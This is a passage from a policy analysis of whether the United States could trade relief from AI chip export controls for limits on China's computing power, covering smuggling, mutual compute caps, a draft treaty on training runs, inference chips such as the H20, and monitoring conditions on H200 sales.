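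Chinese developers have learned to use these chips for some leading models. DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Tom's Hardware. But domestic chips usually perform worse than their specifications suggest because Huawei's software is less mature. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers concluded the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Its specifications alone would suggest about 80%.

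Liang is more optimistic than the American analysts. He told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind, with no real problems in hardware or software, and that the only difficulty was making enough of them. Epoch AI puts the lag at three to four years. But both say the industry cannot meet domestic demand, and Feith notes that executives at Alibaba and Tencent have also publicly called the lack of advanced chips a major constraint.

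### Why Beijing turns chips away

Chinese companies' need for chips counts towards R only if their government agrees. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, and later delayed and capped purchases of the H200. CNAS reports that Chinese customs authorities told agents in early 2026 that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told companies not to buy them "unless necessary". The government reportedly made some approvals conditional on also buying Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70:30 (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*).

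Chinese leaders may well be confident about their chip supply in 2030 and still be short of chips now. The silence about export controls at the September 2026 summit could mean that China no longer needs American chips very much. But if China had plenty of chips, its government would have no reason to warn companies off foreign ones, and Huawei could not raise its prices by 20%. China also threatened countermeasures in November when Washington restricted rented computing power abroad. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that the response would depend on how much the American measures hurt Chinese companies, according to the Hindustan Times.

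Industrial policy explains the purchase limits better. Every H200 that ByteDance buys could have been an order for Huawei, which needs customers to pay for new factories and find the faults in its software. A government trying to build up its own chipmakers would do roughly what Beijing has done: ration finished chips without banning them, require companies to buy domestic ones too, and ask Washington for HBM, as China reportedly did in 2025. Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, has reportedly warned large AI companies that anyone who refuses domestic chips is a traitor.

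Beijing might also be feigning disinterest to get a better offer. Feith suggests that some Chinese officials may be holding out for Blackwell chips, and CNAS noted in January that Beijing's ambiguous policy preserved its leverage before Trump's visit, which was then planned for April. But a buyer using this tactic normally makes a demand eventually, and China made none publicly at the May or September summits. Meanwhile, the purchase limits kept computing power from Chinese developers. The lack of a public demand doesn't rule out bargaining, since China may have asked in private, but it does suggest that any such tactic has produced little so far.

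American statements made China more likely to refuse the chips. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product as a way to keep the country dependent on American technology. Senior Chinese officials, including Ding, reportedly found the remark insulting. Regulators then privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. The same shipment could therefore be worth more to Beijing if Washington did not say it was meant to make China dependent.

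If industrial policy is the main reason, China's government might not be interested in an offer of H200s, even one that could multiply the country's supply. Access to HBM or foundries would fit its aims much better, but the US would then have to decide whether a compute limit was worth strengthening Huawei. That is a much harder decision than whether to sell H200s from existing stock.

### Chips that China rents or smuggles

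Chinese companies need less relief from the export controls because they already use American chips that Washington never licensed for China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be increasing China's AI computing power by more than 60%. The calculation dates from May, six months before the rule on overseas data centres.

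Estimates of smuggling are even less certain. Feith cited Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents, which Epoch AI notes was about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, comparable to what the American developer xAI had. If the total were 1.6 million, the top of Epoch AI's range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power. Trade statistics provide some independent support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling but does not prove that the servers missing from Malaysia's records contained restricted chips.

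The value of relief in a deal depends on how much computing power it would add after companies adjusted. Suppose Chinese companies rent 60,000 H200s in Malaysia and Washington then licenses 100,000 for use in China. If the companies cancel the rentals, their net gain is 40,000 chips, but it would be 100,000 if the November rule had already ended them.

The rule will be difficult to enforce because companies can switch between sources of computing power. Tang and Tran, of the Institute for Security and Technology, expect companies to rent less if they can buy more H200s, since owning chips can be cheaper and protects them from losing access. If Washington restricts rentals, some companies may turn to smugglers. A developer might also split its work among about ten small clusters to stay below a limit on each one. Members of the institute's working group thought regulators might need a threshold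 ten times lower to catch this.

Companies that can already get smuggled chips also have less reason to accept conditions in exchange for licensed ones. Better enforcement of the controls would therefore help Washington even if it intended to trade them away.

### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales would slow the growth of Chinese competitors. They say that developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, and that Huawei will lose the orders it needs to improve. The Trump administration used this argument when it allowed H20 sales in 2025. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the resulting policy a "sliding scale", under which Washington would let Nvidia sell better chips as Huawei's improved. The Biden administration had instead tried to hold China at a fixed level while American technology advanced.

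Rhodium Group points out that a sliding scale would give Beijing a second reason to support Huawei, because each improvement in domestic chips would push Washington to relax its rules further. China could get more relief by building better chips, without accepting any limit on computing power. Chinese companies would also keep investing in alternatives while buying from Nvidia, because Washington had cut them off before.

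Tang and Tran conclude that China would probably use H200 imports as a stopgap while it expands its own production. They add that stricter conditions on American chips may encourage Chinese companies to rely on domestic ones sooner. This is a problem for a deal on compute limits, because its conditions would have to be stricter than those of an ordinary sale.

Feith doubts that the controls are driving China towards self-sufficiency. China came to lead in high-speed rail, solar panels and batteries without comparable American controls, and it was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022.

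Figures from the equipment industry suggest that the controls sped up China's shift to domestic chipmaking tools. Chinese toolmakers had only 10% to 15% of their home market before the United States and its allies tightened their restrictions, despite state subsidies since 2014. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Their share is 40% in etching and in depositing thin films, two of the main steps in making a chip.

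Both arguments can be right. Beijing wanted a domestic industry before the controls, but Chinese factories preferred foreign machines until they risked losing them. Lifting the controls now would not restore that preference, because the factories have seen how quickly foreign supplies can stop. Relief might slow the replacement of foreign machines for a while, but it probably wouldn't reverse it. But analysts cited in the Wall Street Journal report expect China to need at least ten years to match existing extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so relief on advanced lithography would keep its value much longer than relief on etching tools.

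Brookings argued for looser controls, warning that strict ones would let increasingly capable domestic chips take over the high end of the Chinese market. It added that Zhipu had built its GLM-5 model using only Chinese chips. The risk it described remains, even though AI has advanced faster than it assumed.

### Whether efficiency makes chips matter less

The broadest challenge to American leverage is that developers may learn to do more with fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI increasingly improves through better algorithms and cheaper ways of running models. DeepSeek, for example, released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals, partly by using memory more efficiently. Chatham House also expects countries to gain more from using smaller models widely, which requires fewer of the best chips.

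If compute matters less, China has less reason to make concessions for it. But efficiency also helps companies with more chips. A method that halves the computation needed for a given model lets an American developer train two such models, or a single much larger one. Rhodium Group notes that DeepSeek trained R1, the model that first raised doubts about how much compute matters, on Nvidia chips it could no longer buy legally by 2025. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies.

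Wider use of AI may even increase the demand for chips. A small model needs little computing power for each answer, but a country that puts AI into its factories, offices and phones needs a great many answers. Rhodium Group made this point about the H20, a chip that was poor for training large models but well suited to running them. China's plans to spread AI through its economy would give it a use for such chips even if training needed much less computing power.

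Efficiency gains cause more trouble for the limit Washington wants. Suppose an agreement lets China use 10,000 chips for one training run, and better methods halve the computation needed to train a given model each year. After three years, the same ceiling would allow China to train a model that would originally have needed 80,000 chips. China would give up less by accepting the ceiling, so L would fall, but the ceiling would also be worth less to Washington, so V would fall too. Negotiators could lower the ceiling every year to compensate, but they would have to agree in advance on how fast algorithms would improve.

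## Limits on China alone or on both countries

Negotiators would have to decide whether a ceiling on computing power bound China alone or both countries before they could decide how quickly to lower it. If it bound both, the two countries could accept the same total, different totals in an agreed ratio, or the same maximum for any one training run.

### The main options compared

Suppose the United States has 10 units of AI computing power and China has 1, and that without an agreement each country's total would double every year. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that the United States actually has about 11 to 30 times as much as China, so this example understates the American lead.

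| Limit | US after three years | China after three years | US advantage | Who must change plans first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 80 | 8 | 10 times | Nobody |
| Cap of 2 on China alone | 80 | 2 | 40 times | China, after a year |
| Cap of 5 on each | 5 | 5 | None | The US, at once |
| Freeze at present levels | 10 | 1 | 10 times | Both, at once |
| Caps of 10 and 2 | 10 | 2 | 5 times | The US, at once |
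| No training run may use more than 0.5 | 80 | 8 | 10 times | Probably the US |

Equal caps of 5 would burden the United States more, because it would have to switch off half its chips on the first day while China kept building for more than two years. A freeze would stop growth in both countries and preserve the United States' tenfold lead for as long as it lasted. Caps of 10 for the United States and 2 for China would stop American growth but let China double its stock.

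The ceiling also determines how much relief China can use. Under a freeze, China could import chips only to replace old ones. Under a Chinese cap of 2, Washington could sell at most 1 unit, which China would otherwise build for itself within a year. Caps of 5 leave room for 4 units. So the tighter the limit Washington asks for, the less China would gain from buying US chips. It would still gain something, because an H200 is more useful than a Huawei processor with the same total processing performance (TPP).

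If China agreed to a cap of twice its estimated stock, the H200s that the January 2026 rule permits would fill only about a third of the space under the cap.

The limit on training runs differs because it does not cap either country's total stock of chips. In the example, the United States could carry out 20 runs of the maximum size at once, and China could carry out two. Either could use the rest of its chips for experiments or for serving customers. A Chinese developer would reach the limit only by using half the country's computing power to train one model, so the rule would restrict China little at first. The same rule would also apply to both countries, and the United States would keep its larger stock.

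That freedom is a weakness for anyone worried about more than the size of individual models. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI systems, to keep them from becoming too powerful or too fast. Laws and security features built into the chips would enforce the caps.

IFP would instead restrict an activity, automated AI research. The government would decide in advance what level of it posed severe risks. Companies that exceeded that level would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. IFP proposed this as American policy, but two governments could adopt the same thresholds. Neither would have to give up any chips, but inspectors would have to check how the chips were used.

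### The case for limiting China alone

In a one-sided deal, China accepts a ceiling on its computing power, and the United States offers only licences for chip exports in return. American companies carry on as before, with no Chinese inspectors in their data centres and no need for Congress to restrict American developers.

Limits on China alone would also preserve the US lead, which supporters of the controls see as their purpose. Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* argues that the United States probably cannot out-manufacture China and needs better technology to compensate, especially in semiconductors. On this view, equal caps on computing power would be a bad bargain even if China complied perfectly, because China would keep its advantage in making drones, ships and missiles. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories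 had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

But under a one-sided cap, China would give up more each year, even if Washington delivered all the relief in the first year. In the table, the American advantage grows from 10 times to 40 times in three years. Each year, China would have a stronger reason to leave the agreement and less relief left to lose by leaving.

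Negotiators could reduce this problem by tying the Chinese ceiling to the American total. If China could hold up to a fifth of what the United States held, its ceiling would rise from 2 to 16 over the three years. China might accept this easily, since it would have only 8 units without a deal. The deal would insure the United States against a sudden expansion of Chinese chipmaking, but it would not slow China's growth in computing power in the meantime. The United States would also have to tell China how much computing power it had, and find a way to prove it.

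### The case for limiting both

A fixed cap on China alone would keep it in second place permanently, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. The export controls put China in second place less explicitly, and China can hope to outgrow them.

Chinese state media have also asked for rules that apply to both sides. Before the September 2026 talks, China Central Television published a post that many observers took as a statement of Beijing's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, the post demanded that Washington first show that any rules were "equally effective against its own companies". It gave investigations, disclosure and outside audits as examples.

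The think tank considers most of this condition already met. Washington has restricted the release of several American models while exempting Chinese models that anyone can download, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. Equal treatment on safety testing may therefore be a small concession for Washington. But equal treatment on computing power would mean a ceiling on American data centres, which would be a very large one.

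Beijing could value American restraint highly. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party fears an uncontrollable American model, rushed out under pressure from competitors and investors, more than anything its own laboratories might build. If so, an American limit would both make China safer and narrow the gap, and S, the value China puts on US restraint, would be larger than a comparison of chip stocks implies. However, this is an American inference about Chinese thinking. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control but has not said what he would give up to secure American restraint.

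How much a mutual cap would harm the United States depends partly on the export-control relief China gets in return. ChinaTalk concludes that the American lead would probably survive such a cap, partly because China is short of chips. A deal that gave China access to more chips in return would ease that shortage, so the conclusion only partly applies to it. American companies would also lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

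Caps at an agreed ratio fit chip relief better than the other mutual limits do. A cap of 10 for the United States and 2 for China would leave China room to use the chips it buys, and the United States would keep a fivefold advantage without switching anything off. China would still have to accept an inferior position in writing. Japan did that in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3, and it renounced the treaty in 1934. A ratio that improved for China at fixed intervals might last longer, but it would commit the United States to giving up its lead on a schedule.

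### A draft treaty that limits training everywhere

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete agreement that would limit both countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction if developers build it before they know how to control it. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries to stop developers from doing so, for decades if necessary.

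The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs during a training run. It bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much, so the limit is below what leading developers were already using in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site before they start, and smaller runs need no approval. Developers may not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train a finished model further, a rule aimed at powerful models that people have already downloaded and no government can recall.

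A limit on runs is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. By the paper's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same rate, 10,000 H100s would pass the upper limit of 10²⁴ in just over a day. The draft therefore covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold is 253,440 TPP, nearly 50 times lower than the one in the November 2026 rule on remote computing.

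Each country would have 120 days to move such clusters into declared facilities and register the location, type and number of the chips, and would have to update this information at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would have to give two weeks' notice and wait for approval. Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

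Scher and colleagues admit that finding small clusters would be difficult. They expect intelligence services to locate sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think detection could become quite difficult below 100.

The draft would replace the existing export controls with rules that distinguish members from non-members. Members could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval, as long as the coalition's technical body tracked every chip. Sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. The rules for chipmaking equipment would be stricter, with each transfer needing the consent of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could block it. Scher and colleagues explain this stricter treatment by noting that chips last only a few years, whereas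 a country could join, build factories with imported machines, and then leave.

China would thus gain access to American chips by joining, while the United States could still deny it lithography machines. The paper describes permission to make and own AI chips as a positive incentive to join. But the chips would be less useful to China than they are now, because nobody could train a large new model on them. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would also have to stop making AI chips. China's government has rationed H200s to protect Huawei's orders, so it may consider letting foreigners supervise the factories that make Huawei's processors a large concession in return for the right to buy Nvidia's.

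The draft also proposes a drastic response to improvements in algorithms. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do what once took 27 times as much. The treaty would restrict research into better training methods and allow only methods on an approved list in the larger permitted runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for interviews and whistleblowers to reveal much of their work. This surveillance would go far beyond counting chips, and it would apply to American scientists as well as Chinese ones.

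The paper concentrated on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption is now harder to defend, because IFP's 2026 report finds empirical support for the claim that AI companies are increasingly automating their own research. Computing power that runs existing models may therefore need closer control than the draft provides.

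Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would require the United States to give up its lead and that the political will for it does not exist. They propose reaching the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### What officials have said about binding limits

No American or Chinese official is known to have endorsed a binding limit on computing power, for one country or both. On September 8, 2026, Bessent rejected a halt to development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Later that month Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

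Taken literally, Bessent's objection would disappear if China offered to pause too. The Center for American Progress sees that as the optimistic reading and adds that Washington might refuse anyway. Bessent's earlier remarks make a refusal seem more likely. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that in May he said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. In the same article, he described a plan to write American practices and values into AI rules and then "roll those out to the world", which would leave Beijing little to negotiate.

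The closest thing to a Chinese proposal is a phrase quoted by the Center for American Progress, "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI capabilities that could cause serious harm. The phrase concerns what models can do, so a developer could pass such tests with any number of chips. The heads of several American AI companies have gone further than either government by calling for slower AI development, but they cannot commit the US government to it.

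### Smaller things that relief could buy

No official is willing to discuss a ceiling, so Washington might trade relief for a more modest agreement. The Center for American Progress listed five results it wanted from the September talks: an emergency line for AI, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a pledge to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents.

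China has already agreed to the incident channel and a formal AI dialogue without any relief from chip controls. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Washington would be giving up too much if it allowed chip sales in return for more agreements like these.

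A declaration of China's large chip clusters would be worth more, because negotiators cannot set a sensible cap without knowing roughly how much computing power China already has. If China had 3 units in the example instead of 1, a cap of 2 would force it to switch off a third of its chips, and it would refuse terms that Washington thought generous. Estimates of China's chip stock are so uncertain that an error of this size is quite possible.

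American intelligence agencies can probably find the largest sites without a declaration from China. Washington would therefore learn most from the entries for medium-sized and small clusters, where false entries are also hardest to catch. The right to inspect even a few declared sites would make the declaration more credible. Agreeing to this would cause China to lose some secrecy but no computing power.

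Washington could also ask for a limit on American chips alone. Suppose half of China's 1 unit is American and half domestic, and Beijing agrees never to hold more than 1 unit of American chips. If the domestic stock doubled each year, China would have up to 5 units after three years, and the limit would cover only a fifth of them. Washington already decides how many chips it licenses, so a ceiling on licensed sales would add little. A ceiling that also counted smuggled chips would add more, since Beijing would have to help find them. Chinese companies that depend on those chips would object, but Huawei would not, and Beijing has been willing to put Huawei's interests first.

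## Allowing inference chips while limiting training

A limit on training runs would leave China free to use most of its chips for serving customers. Washington could sell China chips that are good at running trained models, or inference, and ask it in return to restrict the training of new models. Chinese factories and hospitals could then use more AI without Chinese developers building larger models. The two governments would need to distinguish training from inference, which they could try to do by examining the chips, the links between them or the workloads they run.

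### Why training and inference need different hardware

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and does a small amount of arithmetic with each. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A chip that reads 4 terabytes a second can read the whole model about 57 times a second, so it can generate at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is.

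To serve more users, a company uses each pass through the model to write one token for each of them. Each added user requires more arithmetic but no more reading of parameters, so with enough users arithmetic becomes the limit. Arithmetic also limits how quickly a chip can take in a long question, because the chip can process all the words together.

Training also relies heavily on processing speed, because each chip works on thousands of tokens at once, calculates how far off the model's predictions were, and works out how to adjust the parameters. The chip must then combine its adjustments with those from all the other chips before the next step, so training needs fast links between chips too. The Institute for Progress accordingly treats processing speed as the usual bottleneck in training and memory bandwidth as the usual one in inference.

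### The H20, H100 and H200 compared

Nvidia designed the H20 around this difference. Lennart Heim, who researches computing power and AI policy, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that the company "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled", meaning memory bandwidth.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on 8-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
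| Total processing performance (TPP) | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory, in gigabytes | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes a second | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Link to neighbouring chips, in gigabytes a second | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The memory and link figures for the H100 and H200 come from Nvidia's product pages. Those pages list a speed of 3,958 trillion operations a second, but this includes a speedup from skipping zeros, which BIS doesn't count. The table gives the speed without it, as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* does. Nvidia's H20 specifications are harder to find, so the H20 figures come from a trade report, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. TPP is the speed multiplied by 8 bits, which agrees with the rounded values for the H20 and H200 in MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025). The H20's TPP is just below 2,400, the level at which BIS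 starts to control chips of moderate density.

The H20 has about 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100. This is close to the advantage reported by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent*, which called one of Nvidia's new chips for China over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The advantage depends on how many people the chip is serving. With the 70-billion-parameter model, and ignoring everything except the parameters, an H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic at about 37 simultaneous users, when it is writing 2,100 tokens a second in total. The H100 matches that total at about 44 users and, with more users, can write nearly seven times as much. The H20 is slower with a long document even when it has only one user. It would need at least 47 seconds to take in 100,000 tokens, against 7 seconds for the H100.

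In practice the H100 may run out of memory before it can use its faster arithmetic, because a chip has to store each user's conversation as well as the model. If the model takes up 70 gigabytes, the H100 has 10 left for conversations and the H20 has 26. Nvidia compared the H100 with the H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed but has more memory. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the company ran 8 requests at a time on an H100 and 32 on an H200, and the H200 was 1.9 times as fast.

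A developer would need about 67,000 H20s to match the computing power of 10,000 H100s for training. The H20's links to neighbouring chips are as fast as the H100's, but the larger cluster needs more electricity and many more network connections.

The H20 is also less competitive with newer chips. Nvidia cites SemiAnalysis tests from April 2026 in which a Blackwell B200 generated text for about $0.02 per million tokens and an H100 for $0.09. The two chips ran different software, which may explain some of the gap. Nvidia has stopped making the H20, according to Brookings, so a deal would need another chip with a similar balance of memory and arithmetic.

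### The case for selling inference chips

Selling China 100,000 H20s would give it 83% of the memory bandwidth of 100,000 H200s but only 15% of the arithmetic throughput. China would get most of the benefit for work that depends on memory bandwidth, while the US would supply far less of the computing power that training needs. In the bargaining sum, R would stay fairly high and C would fall.

In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht sets out the fullest argument for such sales without fully endorsing it. The original controls were meant to keep China from building the most advanced models, and American officials insisted that they did not want to hold back the Chinese economy. China's plans to spread AI through its economy depend on inference, so if Washington blocks inference chips as well, Beijing may conclude that its economic growth has become the target. Leicht thinks Beijing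 could respond with sabotage, further mineral controls or a state-run AI project.

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres partly tested this prediction, because it restricts rented computing power for inference as well as training. China's response has so far been milder than Leicht feared.

Brookings reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20 chips in early 2025 to run inference on DeepSeek's models. Leicht considers having Chinese companies rent chips abroad instead of buying them, but doubts that Beijing would let its economy depend on data centres that Washington could switch off.

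Inference also has military uses, however. A military that analyses surveillance images with AI is doing inference, and it may never train a model. In an open letter described in The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*, twenty former officials and experts warned that the H20 would support autonomous weapons and surveillance. The economic benefits are disputed too. Rhodium Group argues that more inference would strengthen China in smart manufacturing and logistics, where it is already strong. Leicht himself worries that each H20 sold could free a Huawei chip for export to a third country.

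Beijing may not want the offer. In 2024 its planning agency introduced energy-efficiency rules that technically barred new H20 installations, according to Rhodium Group. Washington has also weakened the offer by licensing the H200, which is better than the H20 at both inference and training. Unless Washington stopped licensing the H200, chips like the H20 would now appeal to Beijing only in much larger numbers or on easier terms.

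### Inference as part of training

Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a large model it released in November 2024, on H20s, according to company documentation cited in *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024). Leicht's claim that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model may still be right, because the largest training runs have grown since then. But China also has Huawei processors, smuggled chips and older Nvidia hardware.

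The more important change is the use of reinforcement learning to train models. A model writes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics or coding problem. A checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is part of training, but it is also ordinary text generation, which the H20 does well.

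Suppose a Chinese developer has 10,000 H100s. It uses 4,000 to serve customers, 3,000 to generate attempts for reinforcement learning and 3,000 to update its models. If memory bandwidth limits the first two jobs, about 6,000 H20s could take them over, leaving all 10,000 H100s for updating models. The H20s would free 7,000 H100s despite having the same TPP as 900. These numbers are invented, and the H20s would perform worse if each chip served many users. But the developer would gain training capacity even if it kept a promise never to train on an imported chip.

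Inference also adds to what a model can do after training. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* notes that reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, can use very large amounts of computing power to improve their answers. A company with more inference chips can therefore get better results from the same model. It can also use one model to write training data for the next. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* also mentions agents and automated AI research. An agent that runs experiments or improves training code may contribute to a stronger model without producing any of its training data.

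These uses weaken the distinction between inference and training to different degrees. An agreement could count the computing power used to generate training text as part of the training run. Counting a research agent's work would be much harder, because an agent debugging training code looks much like one debugging a shopping website.

### Drawing the line at the chip

BIS could define an inference chip by its specifications, with a low limit on arithmetic speed and a higher one on memory bandwidth. This rule would be easy to apply because a laboratory can test a chip before it leaves the United States, but it would not limit how many chips a buyer links together. The Institute for Progress argues that limits on single chips matter less once buyers can link them into clusters, where performance per dollar matters more.

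A compute limit stated only in TPP would be loosest for the chips that generate text most efficiently. The hypothetical ceiling of 800 million TPP per data centre would allow about 50,000 H200s or 338,000 H20s, and the H20s would have 5.6 times as much total memory bandwidth. In 2025, the Institute for Progress suggested adding memory bandwidth to the export rules, and a compute limit would need a similar second measure.

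### Drawing the line at the cluster

Limits on how many chips can be linked together separate training from inference better than limits on chip specifications do. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fit in the memory of 11 H20s, so a company could serve millions of people from many small groups of chips, with no communication between the groups. A limit on cluster size would hinder a large training run much more, because its chips need to exchange results constantly.

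US rules already contain a limit of this kind. Exporters may not send H20s to China for use in a "supercomputer". The Institute for Progress calculates that this rule would allow fewer than about 2,700 of the chips at one site. At half their peak speed, 2,700 H20s could do the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3 in about three months. A run of 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times larger, would take them almost eight years. The limit would not prevent training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, but it could hold back much larger ones.

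Chinese companies seem to have ignored the limit. The Institute for Progress concluded that Tencent had probably exceeded it when training Hunyuan-Large, and that the 1.3 million H20s on order in early 2025 would have had to be spread across around 500 separate data centres to comply. Nvidia soon disclosed that the US government regarded the shipments as a violation. The US had imposed the limit as a condition on exports, but China had never accepted it, and no inspectors were checking the sites.

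A much higher threshold would interfere less with ordinary business. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second and connected at over 100 gigabits a second, according to Ansari. A cluster would need roughly 50,000 H100s or 340,000 H20s to reach that computing speed with 8-bit operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order did not cap the size of clusters, but its combination of thresholds for computing and network speed would be a useful starting point for defining a cluster in an agreement.

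Reinforcement learning is the main weakness of a cluster limit, because the chips that generate attempts at tasks can work in separate groups and send only the finished text to the cluster that updates the model. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take up about 40 gigabytes, less than half of one H20's memory. The developer would also have to send each group the updated model from time to time, which for a trillion parameters would take 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection and a little over two hours over a 1-gigabit one. ChinaTalk notes that China's computing power is fragmented across facilities, which has been a disadvantage for training but matters less as inference becomes more important.

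### Drawing the line at the workload

A company could report how much computing power it used for updating models, generating text for training, serving customers and running its own research agents. Governments could then limit some of these uses directly and leave others alone.

The effect of such a limit would depend on what counts as training. Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. A developer that spends 4 × 10²³ operations on updating a model and 8 × 10²³ on generating the attempts it learns from would comply if only the updates counted, but would exceed the ceiling if both did. Negotiators should count both, or developers will move as much of the work as they can into generation. They would also need a rule for text that another company generated months earlier.

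Workload reports require the most trust. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when cloud operators cooperated, but Ansari finds that nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their workloads. Reinforcement learning would make training easier to disguise, since much of it is real inference. A government that distrusts the reports could still count chips and inspect the links between them, which is a reason to use reports alongside a cluster limit rather than alone.

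### A version that could work

An inference exemption would be most defensible if Washington sold a fixed number of chips with plenty of memory but little processing power, and China limited the size of its training clusters. The limit would have to cover chips from every source, or the developer in the example could move its H100s to training. Companies with large clusters would report both the model updates and the text generation in each training run. Washington would count its sales in memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

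This agreement would slow the largest training runs, and China could accept it more easily because its companies could keep serving customers. It would do much less to limit reasoning models or research agents, so Washington should offer less relief from export controls for it than for a ceiling on all of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress suggests that a lead in total inference capacity could become the key to a lead in AI if AI systems do more of the research. In that case, even a well-enforced training limit would fail to cover much of what Washington cares about, and each inference chip sold to China would have to count towards a cap on total computing power.

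## Making chip sales depend on monitoring

The H200 rule of January 2026 is the closest American precedent for selling AI chips to China on conditions. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling H200s under licence, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Still, the rule's conditions show that Washington can check far more before a chip leaves the United States than afterwards.

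### What the H200 conditions can establish

The laboratory test is the firmest condition. The laboratory chooses its own sample from each batch and checks the chips' processing performance, memory and links. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can disqualify it at any time. The test shows Washington what kind of chip is being exported, but the rule doesn't require the laboratory to record serial numbers, which an inspector in China would need to tell these chips from others.

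BIS can enforce the 50% volume cap using shipping records, without inspecting data centres in China. But those records cover only licensed sales, and CNAS points out that the administration can change the rule or approve exports above the cap at any time.

The exporter also has to confirm that no military user will receive the chips or use them remotely. Even if that is true at the time of the sale, it could stop being true a month later. CNAS notes that one Chinese company can easily pass chips to another, and that Chinese law requires commercial firms to assist the military and security services. It cites research finding that nearly three-quarters of the organisations with several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Such a firm could use its chips for military work without moving them.

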